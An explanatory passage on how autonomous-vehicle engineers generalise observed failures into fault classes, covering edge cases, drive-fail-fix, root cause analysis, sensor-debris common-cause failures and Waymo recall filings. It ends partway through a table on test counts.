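# Generalising Observed Failures into Fault Classes in Autonomous Vehicles, and Its Limits

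## What counts as a surprise, and why engineers generalise from it

Sooner or later, an autonomous vehicle meets a situation its engineers did not provide for and handles it badly. The engineers can fix that one case, or they can generalise from it by treating it as one of a wider group of possible failures, called a fault class, and fixing the whole group. For example, after a plastic bag covers one sensor, they might work on everything that could cover a sensor. Developers have a strong reason to generalise, because public roads produce more kinds of trouble than any test fleet will meet. However, a class drawn from past failures includes only the failures that engineers think resemble them.

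### How the car drives, and where

An autonomous car's cameras record images, its radar times the echoes of radio pulses, and its lidar does the same with laser light to measure the distance to many points. Perception software turns this data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels such as "cyclist" or "red traffic light". Prediction software estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then computes a path and speed that avoid those positions and obey the traffic rules, and control software converts the plan into steering, braking and throttle commands. In some newer designs, known as end-to-end, a single trained network does most of this work.

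An error in perception carries through to the later stages. If perception labels a pedestrian as a post, prediction will treat it as stationary, and a planner with no defect of its own may steer the car close past the pedestrian. Perception is also the hardest stage to check. Engineers can test control software against written requirements, but perception relies on machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from example data, and nobody has written a requirement for what a pedestrian looks like. Philip Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years. His slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), match a validation method to each of the other parts of the vehicle but have three question marks beside machine learning.

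Engineers keep the problem manageable by restricting where and when the car drives itself. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed to handle, such as mapped city streets without snow at speeds below 45 miles per hour. A pilot or driver kept older machines within their limits. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a driverless car has to do this for itself, even when an unforeseen event pushes it out of its domain at short notice. A well-chosen domain reduces surprises but cannot eliminate them, since an ordinary city street in fair weather still has parades, burst water mains and people in costume.

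### Faults, failures and surprises

In safety engineering, a fault is a defect or abnormal condition inside a system, such as a broken wire or a wrong line of code. A failure is the loss of correct behaviour that follows when the fault takes effect. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, a car malfunctions when it does something its designers did not intend. Koopman and Widen observe that this approach assumes a car will be safe if it carries out its designers' intent perfectly. On public roads, that intent may itself have gaps. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these as "functional insufficiencies", meaning that either the specification is incomplete or the technology is not good enough. An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour when a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, occurs.

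A surprise is a situation that exposes a gap in what the designers required, trained for or knew about the world. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes an early perception system that his team found had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently never trained it in rain or around construction zones, so its training included few yellow raincoats and work vests. A system with that gap can learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign.

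An ordinary implementation bug is different. The usual computer format for decimal numbers includes a special value for infinity, and Koopman's 2018 slides describe a robot whose joint spun like a windmill when it received infinity as its target angle. A check that rejects impossible numbers fixes the problem. A tester can find the error by feeding odd values into the interface, without knowing anything about streets or weather. The yellow-clothing failure could occur without any such coding error, and finding it required someone to think of raincoats or encounter one.

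Some incidents are harder to classify. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, one with a pivot in the middle. The tracking software followed the front half of the bus and discarded its detection of the back half, which the car then hit. A programmer may have written a faulty rule for merging two detections into one vehicle, or the rule may have worked as intended and the designers had never considered a vehicle that bends. The crash would look the same to a bystander in either case, so only an investigation of the cause can establish which happened.

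A surprise type is one narrow kind of surprise, such as a plastic bag over the roof lidar. A fault class is a group of related surprise types that engineers hypothesise from one or more observed cases and try to address together. For example, people in yellow raincoats make up one surprise type. An engineer who blames missing kinds of clothing might group it with Halloween costumes and heavy parkas in July, while one who blames the colour would group it with yellow umbrellas and yellow lorries. Either engineer could be wrong about what the failures have in common. An isolated type is a surprise type that fits none of the classes the engineers have formed.

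### Edge cases and corner cases

Engineers and journalists more often speak of "edge cases" and "corner cases", sometimes interchangeably. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) distinguishes them, in a passage that Koopman also published on his blog alongside *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019). It defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention and has not yet had it, so a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have dealt with it. "Rare" is relative to the size of the fleet. An event that one car would meet once in a thousand years happens ten times a year in a fleet of ten thousand.

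A corner case is a combination of conditions that are each ordinary. Kane and colleagues give the example of an iced-over road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers ought to expect each of these conditions, though all four may rarely occur at once. If the car can handle the combination without special design work, the combination is only a corner case. A corner case is also an edge case only if it is infrequent and produces some new effect. For example, glare off the ice might hide the pedestrian from the cameras when the car needs a much longer distance to stop, and separate tests of glare on dry roads and of ice under cloud might not have revealed this problem.

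Other edge cases involve no combination of conditions. Kane and colleagues mention a unique road sign, an unexpected kind of animal on a highway, and a light haze that a human driver would hardly notice but that makes perception fail. Engineers can systematically generate and run a great many corner cases by combining conditions they already know about, but this won't produce an unknown animal, and a human test designer might never think to test the haze. Which edge cases remain after this work depends on the operational design domain, the test plan and partly on luck, because odd situations turn up in the training data and trials by chance.

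Usage elsewhere varies. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) applies "corner case" to rare and challenging situations in general, and defines it by how data relates to the training distribution, without a hand-written specification. By 2026, Koopman no longer required edge cases to be rare. He now uses the term for anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is in the world. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the trouble Waymo's robotaxis have had around school buses often does not count as an edge case, because school buses are relatively common. Under Koopman's newer definition, it would count if the training data included too few of them. He adds that companies use the term to dismiss embarrassing incidents, as though rare incidents were harmless.

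"Surprise" avoids most of this dispute because its definition does not depend on frequency. It is also narrower in one respect than the 2019 sense of "edge case". Kane and colleagues include situations that happen to trigger an ordinary implementation defect, whereas "surprise" excludes them because the defect is simply a bug.

### Drive-fail-fix and its ancestor in aviation

The simplest way to deal with surprises is to drive until one appears, fix the problem and drive on. This approach, called drive-fail-fix, descends from the fly-fix-fly of early aviation. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes the older procedure: investigators reconstruct the cause of an accident, engineers act to prevent another with the same cause, and the remedy eventually enters standards and regulations.

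Learning from past failures works under the right conditions. *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, says it works best with low, slow aircraft. Leveson considers it very effective for airliners too, when combined with hazard analysis and fail-safe design, because airliner designs change slowly and lessons from one aircraft apply to the next. But when manufacturers introduced computer-mediated controls and electronic cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of error.

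The weakness of fly-fix-fly became clear with ballistic missiles. Within 18 months of the United States putting 71 Atlas F missiles into service, four had blown up in their silos. In one silo, the designers had planned the elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile, and had not considered that a crew running a test would have to lower it still full of fuel. The drive mechanism held until the last five feet, when the missile fell and destroyed the silo. This was a surprise in the same sense that applies to cars, a gap in the requirements. Leveson reports that the programme retired the whole weapon because the modifications would have cost too much. Fly-fix-fly did reduce repeat accidents with identical causes, but the Department of Defense concluded that it was too costly and that, with nuclear weapons, waiting for the first accident was unacceptable.

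The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) calls the replacement "identify-analyze-control", which means looking for hazards in the design before anything has crashed. Its evidence that this reduces accidents is suggestive at best. The Navy's F-4 fighter, which had no formal safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 5.77 for the F-14, whose airframe had one. The handbook acknowledges that newer technology and different operating conditions probably contributed to the difference.

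Generalisation lies between the two doctrines. Engineers start from a failure that has happened, as in fly-fix-fly, and then look for related failures that have not.

### Why repairing single cases is slow

Fly-fix-fly worked for airliners because their designs changed slowly, but developers of autonomous vehicles revise the software throughout road testing. Kane and colleagues argue that miles driven before the last safety-relevant change generally should not count as evidence for the current version, partly because a repair can introduce a new fault.

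The distances involved make this a severe restriction. American traffic killed 1.18 people per 100 million vehicle miles in 2016, or about one for every 85 million miles. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its cars, each carrying one person, do at least as well. If fatal failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, Kane and colleagues give the required test distance as

T = χ²(0.95, 2r + 2) × M / 2

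Here M is the 85 million miles, r is the number of deaths during the test, and χ² is the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom. With no deaths the test takes 255 million miles. One death raises the total to 403 million and a second to 535 million. These figures apply to a car that stays the same throughout the test. A team that relies only on road testing and repairs the car after each failure must start again from zero every time.

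The calculation concerns proof, and a company may well improve its cars without proving anything, but repairing failures one at a time has its own difficulties. Engineers have to find the true cause of each failure and show that they have found it, which Kane and colleagues consider especially hard when the repair is to retrain a learned component. Engineers also have to assume that a new surprise will do little damage before they fix its cause. That assumption holds if surprises affect one car at a time, but a blizzard affects every car in a region at once, and on Halloween the whole fleet meets unfamiliar-looking pedestrians on the same evening.

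Simulation can repeat a known rare event thousands of times without waiting for it to happen on the road or endangering anybody, but it cannot supply the list of events worth simulating. In his slides, Koopman likewise criticises simulators and closed test tracks for testing only what somebody has already thought of.

### The heavy tail safety ceiling

The most serious objection to drive-fail-fix, which Koopman raised in his 2018 position paper "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling", is that surprises may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very many individually rare events together make up a large share of the total. A team could then repair every type of surprise it meets and leave the overall danger almost unchanged, because most of the danger would come from types it has not met.

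Koopman writes in the abstract that using observed road data to hypothesise classes of unusual situations "will help", but that a heavy tail of surprises could still make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by a simplistic drive-fail-fix process. He concludes that cars will have to be robust to novelty and detect when they are facing a surprise, so that they can stay safe while uncertain.

The argument depends on the shape of the distribution, which Koopman did not claim to have measured. On a slide from October 2018 he wrote "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". By 2026 he had dropped the question mark and thought it unlikely that anyone would solve the training problem in the foreseeable future, but he still described the heavy tail as something experts should expect on open roads.

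How much generalisation can achieve also depends on how many surprise types share a cause, which is unknown. Ten thousand rare types might share a few dozen underlying gaps, such as clothing missing from the training data. In that case one good class removes hundreds of types that no test car has met. If nearly every type has its own cause, forming classes is hardly quicker than repairing cases one by one. Developers can find out which is true only by tracing particular failures back to their causes, and many may not be doing so. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* claims that failures in most autonomous driving systems are still treated as isolated clips in enormous datasets, without anyone establishing which reflect a reproducible weakness. Mobileye makes driving systems and was promoting its own diagnostic tool, so it may overstate the problem.

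## Deriving a fault class from one failure, with debris over several sensors as the example

To derive a fault class from a single failure, engineers reconstruct the event, replay it with one factor changed at a time to identify the causes, and then decide which feature to generalise. Suppose a plastic bag settles over a robotaxi's roof lidar and the car then clips a cyclist. Engineers could generalise from the bag, the obvious choice, or they could equally place the event in a class of blocked sensors or a class of cases in which the software mistakes missing data for an empty road.

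### Reconstructing and replaying the event

Engineers start from the car's log, which typically holds timestamped sensor data, object lists, predictions, planned paths and control commands. They work backwards from the collision to the earliest stage whose output was wrong. In the bag example, they might find that the planner chose a path through the cyclist, that the cyclist had disappeared from the object list two seconds earlier, and that the lidar had stopped returning points from the road ahead just before that.

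This order of events suggests that the bag caused the failure but does not prove it, since a passing van could have hidden the cyclist at the same moment. To test this, engineers use counterfactual analysis, replaying the event with one thing changed and everything else held fixed. If they remove the bag and the cyclist stays on the list, the bag contributed to the failure, but if she still drops off the list, something else was enough to cause it.

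Several research tools automate such replays. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) describes an experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, that removes each object from a scene in turn and measures how the car's driving changes. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), the tool ROCAS re-runs a scenario while altering both software settings and physical conditions. Trying every combination of changes would take too long, so the method in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) first identifies which elements of a failing scenario have to change, then looks for a safe variant by changing only those. Its evaluation also measures how close each variant stays to the original failure, because a replay with no bag, no cyclist and no traffic would end safely without showing what caused the failure.

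ROCAS and a similar tool, DiaVio, need a scenario they can re-run in simulation, which a crash on a public street does not provide. A recording contains only what the sensors picked up along the path the car actually took. If a change makes the car brake earlier, the recorded images no longer match its position, and a simulator has to generate new ones, which introduces inaccuracies. *From Ambiguous Tickets* avoids this problem with a workflow for heavy vehicles that uses only the incident recording. Engineers do not have to rebuild the scene, but without re-running the event they cannot confirm a hypothesis by removing the suspected cause.

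Even a perfect replay can return too many causes. In May 2024, a Waymo robotaxi that was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a defect notice to the American regulator, the company listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
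- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole lay in the car's intended path.
- No other object stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

On this account, changing any one of the four would have prevented the crash, so engineers who replayed it and changed them one at a time would find four necessary causes. They could then build a fault class around gaps in the map or around objects with wrongly low damage scores, and the two classes would share few members apart from this pole. Waymo fixed both problems by changing how its software responds to poles and adding the missing road edges to its maps.

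One-factor replays can also miss a cause. If two faults are each enough to produce the failure, repairing only one will not prevent it. Engineers who repair the first fault, then restore it and repair the second, will see the failure both times and may wrongly rule out both faults.

### How a wrong diagnosis gives a wrong class

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha came close to such a misdiagnosis and explained how they avoided it. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes on highways while a human supervises. The version they tested is long out of date, but its failures are unusually well documented because the researchers could read the code.

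They ran OpenPilot in CARLA, in ten-second highway scenes with five other vehicles, and varied the weather, starting positions and traffic behaviour. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided or came within 0.1 seconds of colliding. About one run in 10,000 failed, which at the speeds involved is one failure every 1,250 miles.

Norden and colleagues plotted the failures and found four clusters, one for each combination of weather (sun or rain) and relative speed between the vehicles (low or high). In direct sun or heavy rain, the vision system became very uncertain about the vehicles ahead and the edges of the lane, so perception looked like the main cause. An engineer who stopped there would have defined a fault class of conditions that dazzle or obscure a camera, such as low sun, oncoming headlights and spray, and collected more training images of them.

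The debugging output from one of the sunlight crashes showed that the planner also contributed. Once the sun blinded the camera, perception correctly reported that it was very uncertain about the position of the car in front. The planner received this uncertainty with the position estimate but did not use it to drive more cautiously. The estimated position had shifted well forward of the real car, so the planner computed a path that was safe for a vehicle further away and accelerated into the real one. Norden and colleagues conclude that vision was clearly a cause of these crashes, though not the only one, and that nobody could have found the problem by examining perception or the planner alone.

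The second diagnosis gives a different class. Anything that makes a position estimate uncertain could trigger the planner's flaw, including fog, a vehicle half hidden behind another, or a bag over the camera. Training only the vision system on glare would have stopped the observed crashes but left the car vulnerable to these other triggers, while correcting only the planner would have made the car safer but still prone to losing track of traffic whenever the sun was low. The researchers recommended both repairs.

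These tests did not include radar, because CARLA had no model of one. Most cars with OpenPilot used radar to help detect vehicles, so real cars might have avoided some of the crashes. This casts more doubt on the figure of 1,250 miles than on the diagnosis, because a working radar would have hidden the planner's flaw without removing it. The flaw would have reappeared when something impaired the radar as well.

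Engineers can make the opposite mistake of assuming that failures with the same outcome have the same cause. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to produce variants of known failures while keeping the original cause. They took 30 failures that an automatic search had found in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Six language models each wrote one variant of every failure from a description of how it happened. Of the 180 variants, 94 set off a detector for collisions, red-light violations, lane departures or a stuck car. Reviewers then checked the videos and traces and confirmed the original mechanism in only 65 variants. They judged another 34 borderline.

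When the models received only a summary of the scene and the name of the symptom, 53 of 180 variants kept the mechanism. The difference between 65 and 53 could be due to chance (p = 0.104), so this is only weak evidence that describing the cause helped. The result depended strongly on the starting failure. Variants of failures with a single symptom kept the mechanism 62.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for failures that combined three symptoms. If even deliberate copies of a failure often fail for another reason, similar appearance alone is a poor reason to put two road incidents in the same class.

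### Interventional root cause analysis

Replaying an event shows which outside conditions mattered. To find which software module went wrong, engineers can similarly correct one module's output and see whether the failure disappears. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou et al., NDSS 2025) describes an automated way to do this for perception software.

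Such software is a network of modules. In Autoware, for example, one module detects objects in lidar data with a neural network, another groups nearby lidar points into clusters, and a third detects objects in camera images. Other modules merge their results, estimate each object's shape and track it over time. A module may produce a wrong output only because its input was wrong.

The method first records every module's output and compares it with the objects that were really there. It marks whether the module missed an object, reported one that did not exist, misclassified one, or got its position or dimensions wrong. It then combines these marks with a map of which module feeds which to produce a list of suspect modules.

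It then replaces a suspect module's output with the correct one and runs the system again. Where several branches of the network merge, it starts with the branch that has the fewest modules. If correcting that branch repairs the merged result, the method follows the branch and discards the others. If the result stays wrong, it discards the branch and identifies the merging module as faulty, since a working one would have picked up the correct input. Within a single chain of modules, it corrects the first half all at once. A failure that persists must have a cause in the second half. The method also searches the first half separately, checking for errors at the end of that half so that faults further along cannot hide them. It keeps dividing the chain until it has identified every module as faulty or sound.

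Wang and colleagues tested this on seven groups of real faults that developers had reported for Autoware. They measured precision P, the share of blamed modules that were truly at fault, and recall R, the share of faulty modules that the method found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The method had a precision of 95.77%, a recall of 95.07% and an F1 of 95.39%. The best of three competing methods scored 74.99%, mainly because it missed modules. On average, a diagnosis took three interventions and less than five minutes.

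The headline score relies on a lenient scoring method. Many of these failures had two or three separate causal paths, and Wang and colleagues compared each answer only with the true path it matched best. When they counted the modules on all the paths, the F1 for the version of Autoware that combines cameras and lidar fell from 97.47% to 78.32%. With several artificially injected faults at once, the F1 was 88.59% even under best-match scoring.

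Finding one complete path is often enough to repair the original failure, but a fault class may depend on the other paths. In one reported case, Autoware missed a cyclist beside a car. The neural network failed because the cyclist's lidar points overlapped with the car's, and the clustering module failed because it merged the two into a single object. Correcting either module would have allowed Autoware to detect the cyclist, but the clustering fault could also affect a child standing next to a parent, or any other pair of objects close together. Wang and colleagues later saw a similar failure on a real street, when their own test car missed a pedestrian standing next to a stationary car 13 metres ahead. The pedestrian was detected once the clustering module's output was corrected.

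The method requires the correct output for every module it corrects. A simulator can supply this, but in the street test a person on site had to establish which objects were present. The method also assumes that each fault on a causal path is enough to cause the failure by itself. Wang and colleagues say they have not found a perception failure in Autoware that required several faults together, but Waymo's pole crash, in which four conditions combined, suggests that whole cars can fail this way.

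The method covers only perception, but it can help rule out perception as the cause of a failure. In another Autoware case, the car stopped in front of an uphill ramp. The analysis found that object recognition was not at fault. Further work showed that the planner was receiving raw lidar points as well as the finished object list, and was treating the points from the ramp as an obstacle. As with OpenPilot, the symptom suggested a perception fault, but the fault was in how planning used the data it received. This may be common in robotics. *From Ambiguous Tickets* cites a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven robotic systems, which found that failures often span several communicating components even when the fix changes only one file.

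To define a fault class, engineers need to know both which module was faulty and which feature of the outside world triggered the fault. They cannot identify the trigger from the module's name alone.

### Working through the debris case

Suppose engineers remove the bag from the roof lidar and the cyclist stays on the object list. When they cover the lidar with a wet leaf of the same size, she disappears from the list again, so the failure doesn't depend on the bag being plastic. They then put the bag back and change the software to mark the blocked region as "unknown" instead of "empty", and the car slows down in time. The failure therefore had two causes: something blocked the lidar's view, and the software treated the missing data as a clear road.

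This diagnosis suggests a class in which foreign material covers one or more sensors and the car keeps driving as though its view were complete. To map the class, the engineers list the features of the original event and vary each one.

| Feature | Original event | Other values to consider | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Dry plastic bag | Wet leaves, mud, packed snow, cardboard | Radar passes through thin dry plastic much more easily than through wet mud |
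| Sensors covered | Roof lidar | One camera, the lidar and front camera together, everything on one side | Another sensor may or may not cover the same area |
| Extent | Whole view | One third of the view, or a thin film over all of it | Partial data can look normal to monitoring software |
| Duration | Rest of the trip | Half a second, or a bag that flaps on and off | Tracking software can bridge a short gap |
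| Onset | Sudden | Dirt that builds up over an hour | A monitor that looks for a sudden drop will miss a slow decline |
| Driving situation | City street with a cyclist ahead | Parked, in the middle of a junction, at higher speed | The time and space available for a safe response differ |

The features also interact. Half a second with blocked sensors hardly matters when the car is parked, but at 45 miles per hour the car travels ten metres in that time. A bag that flaps on and off the sensors may be worse than one that stays in place, because each brief return of good data could reset a timer that was about to raise an alarm.

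Some variations fall outside the class. A branch that lands on the car may cover a lidar, but it may also crack the lidar's window or knock the sensor out of alignment, which calls for different tests and repairs. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of outward-facing sensors by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which combine several causes. The bag is an environmental fault and the branch could be a synergistic one. The paper reports that earlier research has covered compound faults only marginally, so engineers will find little published guidance on them.

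Other variations share only the object with the original event. If a bag drifts across the road and the car brakes hard for it, the sensors are working but the software has misjudged the object. That failure belongs in the same class as braking for steam or blown leaves, although an incident database might file it with the original event under "plastic bag".

The table contains many more combinations than anyone would want to run, and the engineers choose among them when they design the tests. At this stage, they only need to know that each variation would plausibly cause a failure through the mechanism they have identified.

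### Why debris defeats redundancy

Developers fit several kinds of sensor so that one can compensate if another fails. The safety argument for this usually assumes that the sensors fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Debris breaks that assumption because one sheet of wet cardboard can cover both a lidar and the camera mounted beside it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several components.

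Some invented numbers show how much difference it makes. Suppose that something blocks each of three sensors for one hundred-thousandth of the time, so that p = 10⁻⁵. If the blockages are independent, the probability that all three are blind at a given moment is

p³ = 10⁻¹⁵

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's blockages come from events that cover all three. With β for this shared fraction, the probability becomes approximately

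βp + ((1 − β)p)³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

The second term, for coinciding independent blockages, is too small to affect the rounded result. The shared events make total blindness 500 million times more likely. For a fleet of 10,000 cars driving around the clock, they raise the calculated total from less than a thousandth of a second of total blindness per year to about 44 hours.

Even a tiny shared fraction makes the independent estimate too low. The βp term equals p³ when β = p², which here means one blockage in ten billion covers all three sensors. Fleet testing could not show that the true fraction is lower than that.

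The formula also changes which repairs are worthwhile. If blockages were independent, halving the time each sensor spends blocked would cut the time all three are blocked by a factor of eight, but when shared events dominate, it cuts that time only by half. Adding a fourth sensor next to the other three helps very little if the same cardboard covers it too. Because p is the frequency of blockages multiplied by how long they last, a cleaning system that clears a lens in four seconds instead of forty reduces p tenfold for the material it can remove, but it does nothing about a bag caught on the roof.

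*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) observes that cars traditionally combine camera, radar and lidar data into a single model of their surroundings, so the views overlap but are not independent. It considers redundant and independent sensing channels as an alternative. These would help when mud covers only the camera, but a large enough piece of debris can block both channels.

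Sensors can fail together without anything touching them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object that both radar and lidar miss, because the algorithms for each sometimes have difficulty separating still objects from the background. Using sensors that work on different physical principles reduces such shared weaknesses, but according to the framework it cannot entirely eliminate them. Neural networks may be another source of shared errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) found that developers cannot assume networks will make independent errors, even when the networks receive different data. Those experiments were preliminary and do not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras and radar.

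The 5% in the calculation is only an illustration. A developer would have to estimate the true fraction from incident logs, and events that cover every sensor may be too rare to appear in them. The original failure affected one sensor, so engineers have to vary the number of sensors covered as well as the object that covers them. If they vary only the objects that could cover a lidar, they will miss the cases in which debris is most dangerous.

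### Choosing how wide to draw the class

The engineers now have to decide how broad the class should be. "Plastic bags over the roof lidar" is easy to test, but it excludes leaves, mud and the front camera. "Any sensor loss" includes all of these, along with broken cables, frozen images and misaligned radars. But it gives no usable requirement, because these faults produce different signals and need different responses. For example, a misaligned radar keeps delivering data that look complete, so a monitor that checks for missing data will not detect it.

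Scenarios at four levels of detail help engineers make this choice explicit. A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary language, for example "foreign material covers several sensors while the car drives itself in a city". An abstract scenario states the same situation as formal relations that software can process, mostly without numbers. It might specify that the material covers at least two sensors, that their fields of view overlap, and that a cyclist is inside the overlap.

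A logical scenario gives ranges for the parameters. The material might block 30% to 100% of each affected sensor's view, take from a tenth of a second to an hour to build up, and stay for anywhere from one second to the rest of the trip, with the vehicle travelling at up to 45 miles per hour. A concrete scenario fixes every value and can be run as a test. In one, wet cardboard completely covers the roof lidar and front camera within 0.2 seconds while the vehicle is travelling at 30 miles per hour with a cyclist 40 metres ahead.

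The wording of the functional and abstract scenarios determines which kinds of event belong to the class, and the ranges in the logical scenario determine how extreme each event may be. Changing "several sensors" to "the roof lidar" narrows the class, and changing "foreign material covers" to "anything disables" widens it. A class is probably too wide if nobody can write a logical scenario for it. Engineers can describe all debris with a common set of parameters, such as extent and duration, but they have no such set for "any sensor loss", because a power fault involves voltages and a misalignment involves angles.

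A class of the right width also allows a requirement with numbers in it. Suppose that once debris covers the lidar and front camera, the remaining sensors reliably detect a cyclist only at distances of up to d = 20 metres. Suppose also that the car takes t = 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at a = 4 metres per second squared. To stop in time for a stationary cyclist, its speed v must satisfy

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

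This gives a maximum of 10.8 metres per second, or about 24 miles per hour. Engineers could then require the car to slow to that speed within a set time of losing both sensors, and test this in any of the concrete scenarios. A requirement such as "The car shall handle sensor loss safely" gives them no speed or time to measure.

Engineers can decide how broad the fault class should be by starting from the original event and relaxing one feature at a time. They stop when a replay fails through a different mechanism, or when the car would need to respond differently. The result is still a judgement. A broad definition protects against more related failures, but it may also make the car slow down or stop for harmless smudges, and a robotaxi that stops in a live lane is itself a hazard.

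### How widely Waymo drew its classes

Developers rarely publish their fault classes, but American law requires them to describe safety defects when they issue a recall. Waymo's recall filings therefore show how one company describes a group of related failures.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup that faced backwards at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind in that next lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

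Waymo defined this class narrowly, as a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle has a significant steering angle, so that the vehicle stays at an angle to the tow truck and persistently fails to follow its track. Under these conditions, Waymo's software could wrongly predict where the towed vehicle would go. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, left these conditions out of its summary, which mentions only inaccurate predictions about "a towed vehicle" and so, read literally, covers every towed vehicle.

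Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", but that did little to reduce the risk of a second collision. Both cars ran the same software, so once the tow truck had caused one collision, any other Waymo car that came up behind it in the same position was likely to collide too. This was in effect a common-cause failure across the fleet. The narrow definition also leaves out plausible similar cases, such as a trailer sliding sideways on ice or a long load that swings out as a lorry turns. Waymo did not explain how it changed the software, so the repair may cover more than the declared defect.

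Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers a much wider class, collisions with "chains, gates, and other gate-like roadway barriers". The regulator had asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo says it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before the regulator opened its investigation.

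This class groups the failures by what the car hit. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the object "or" how it responded after detecting it, and these could be separate mechanisms. The car may fail to detect a thin chain because the chain returns too few lidar points, or it may detect a solid gate and still choose the wrong response. If a class requires a shared cause, these failures seem to belong to at least two classes. "Gate-like" also has no measurable boundary, so two engineers could disagree about whether it includes a rope or a strip of construction tape.

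The wide definition still helped, because a team that had defined the class as "chains across driveways" after the first incident might have treated the first gate collision as unrelated. Waymo reports that software released in November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, which is a weaker claim than eliminating them. The last of the nine additional collisions happened on 11 December 2024, after the release but before every car had received it. Waymo does not state which version the car involved was running.

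The pole recall falls between the two. Its class covers any pole or "pole-like permanent object", but only when all four of its conditions hold. One condition is a score inside Waymo's software, so nobody outside the company could tell from the street whether a particular pole belonged to the class. NHTSA had used a broader class when it opened its investigation, eight days before the pole crash. It placed gates and chains under "stationary and semi-stationary objects", a group that would have included the pole. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) that the regulator closed the case after Waymo had issued separate recalls for poles and barriers.

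Waymo has also defined a class by where the car is driving. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on "higher speed roadways" that may slow for a flooded lane but not stop. The car detects the flood, so more training on pictures of standing water might not fix the failure.

These filings are imperfect evidence of engineering practice, because a company has legal and commercial reasons to define a defect narrowly, and its engineers may work with broader classes in private. Waymo (2024) explained that its towed-truck recall served to inform the public of a software update that it had begun to deploy in December 2023. In the filings for the towed truck, the pole and the barriers, the company entered "not reported" as the cause. It partly explained the towed-truck failure in a blog post, quoted in the news report *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the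 same truck*, where it blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. That describes what triggered the wrong prediction but not why the software made it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the same software would also have made a wrong prediction about a trailer sliding on ice.

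## Turning a fault class into tests, training data and design changes

After defining a fault class, engineers must turn it into tests that a computer or a test driver can run, and then choose a repair. The class of debris-covered sensors yields hundreds of thousands of possible tests. Engineers can reduce that number sharply, but each reduction relies on an assumption about how the car fails.

### Counting the tests

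A test specifies a starting scene, a fault and a condition for passing. For example, the car might be travelling at 30 miles per hour with a cyclist ahead when wet mud covers its lidar and front camera. The car passes the test if it slows to 24 miles per hour within two seconds.

Suppose the car has eight sensors in a ring around its roof. The engineers choose four levels of coverage (25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a sensor's view), five durations, six materials and ten driving situations. Eight sensors have 2⁸ − 1 = 255 subsets with at least one member, so the full set of tests is

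255 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 10 = 306,000

A single sheet of cardboard is unlikely to cover the front and rear sensors and leave the ones between them clear. If engineers assume that debris covers only an unbroken run of neighbouring sensors, 57 patterns remain, with eight for each run length from one to seven and one for all eight sensors. The total falls to 57 × 1,200 = 68,400.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number much further. It assumes that most failures depend on only one or two parameter values, such as mud on a particular group of sensors, so each pair of values only has to appear together in at least one test. Each test contains one sensor pattern and one driving situation, so covering every combination of the two takes at least 57 × 10 = 570 tests. The same 570 tests can be arranged to cover all the remaining pairs of values as well.

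| Test set | Fewest tests | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset of sensors | 306,000 | The chosen values represent those in between |
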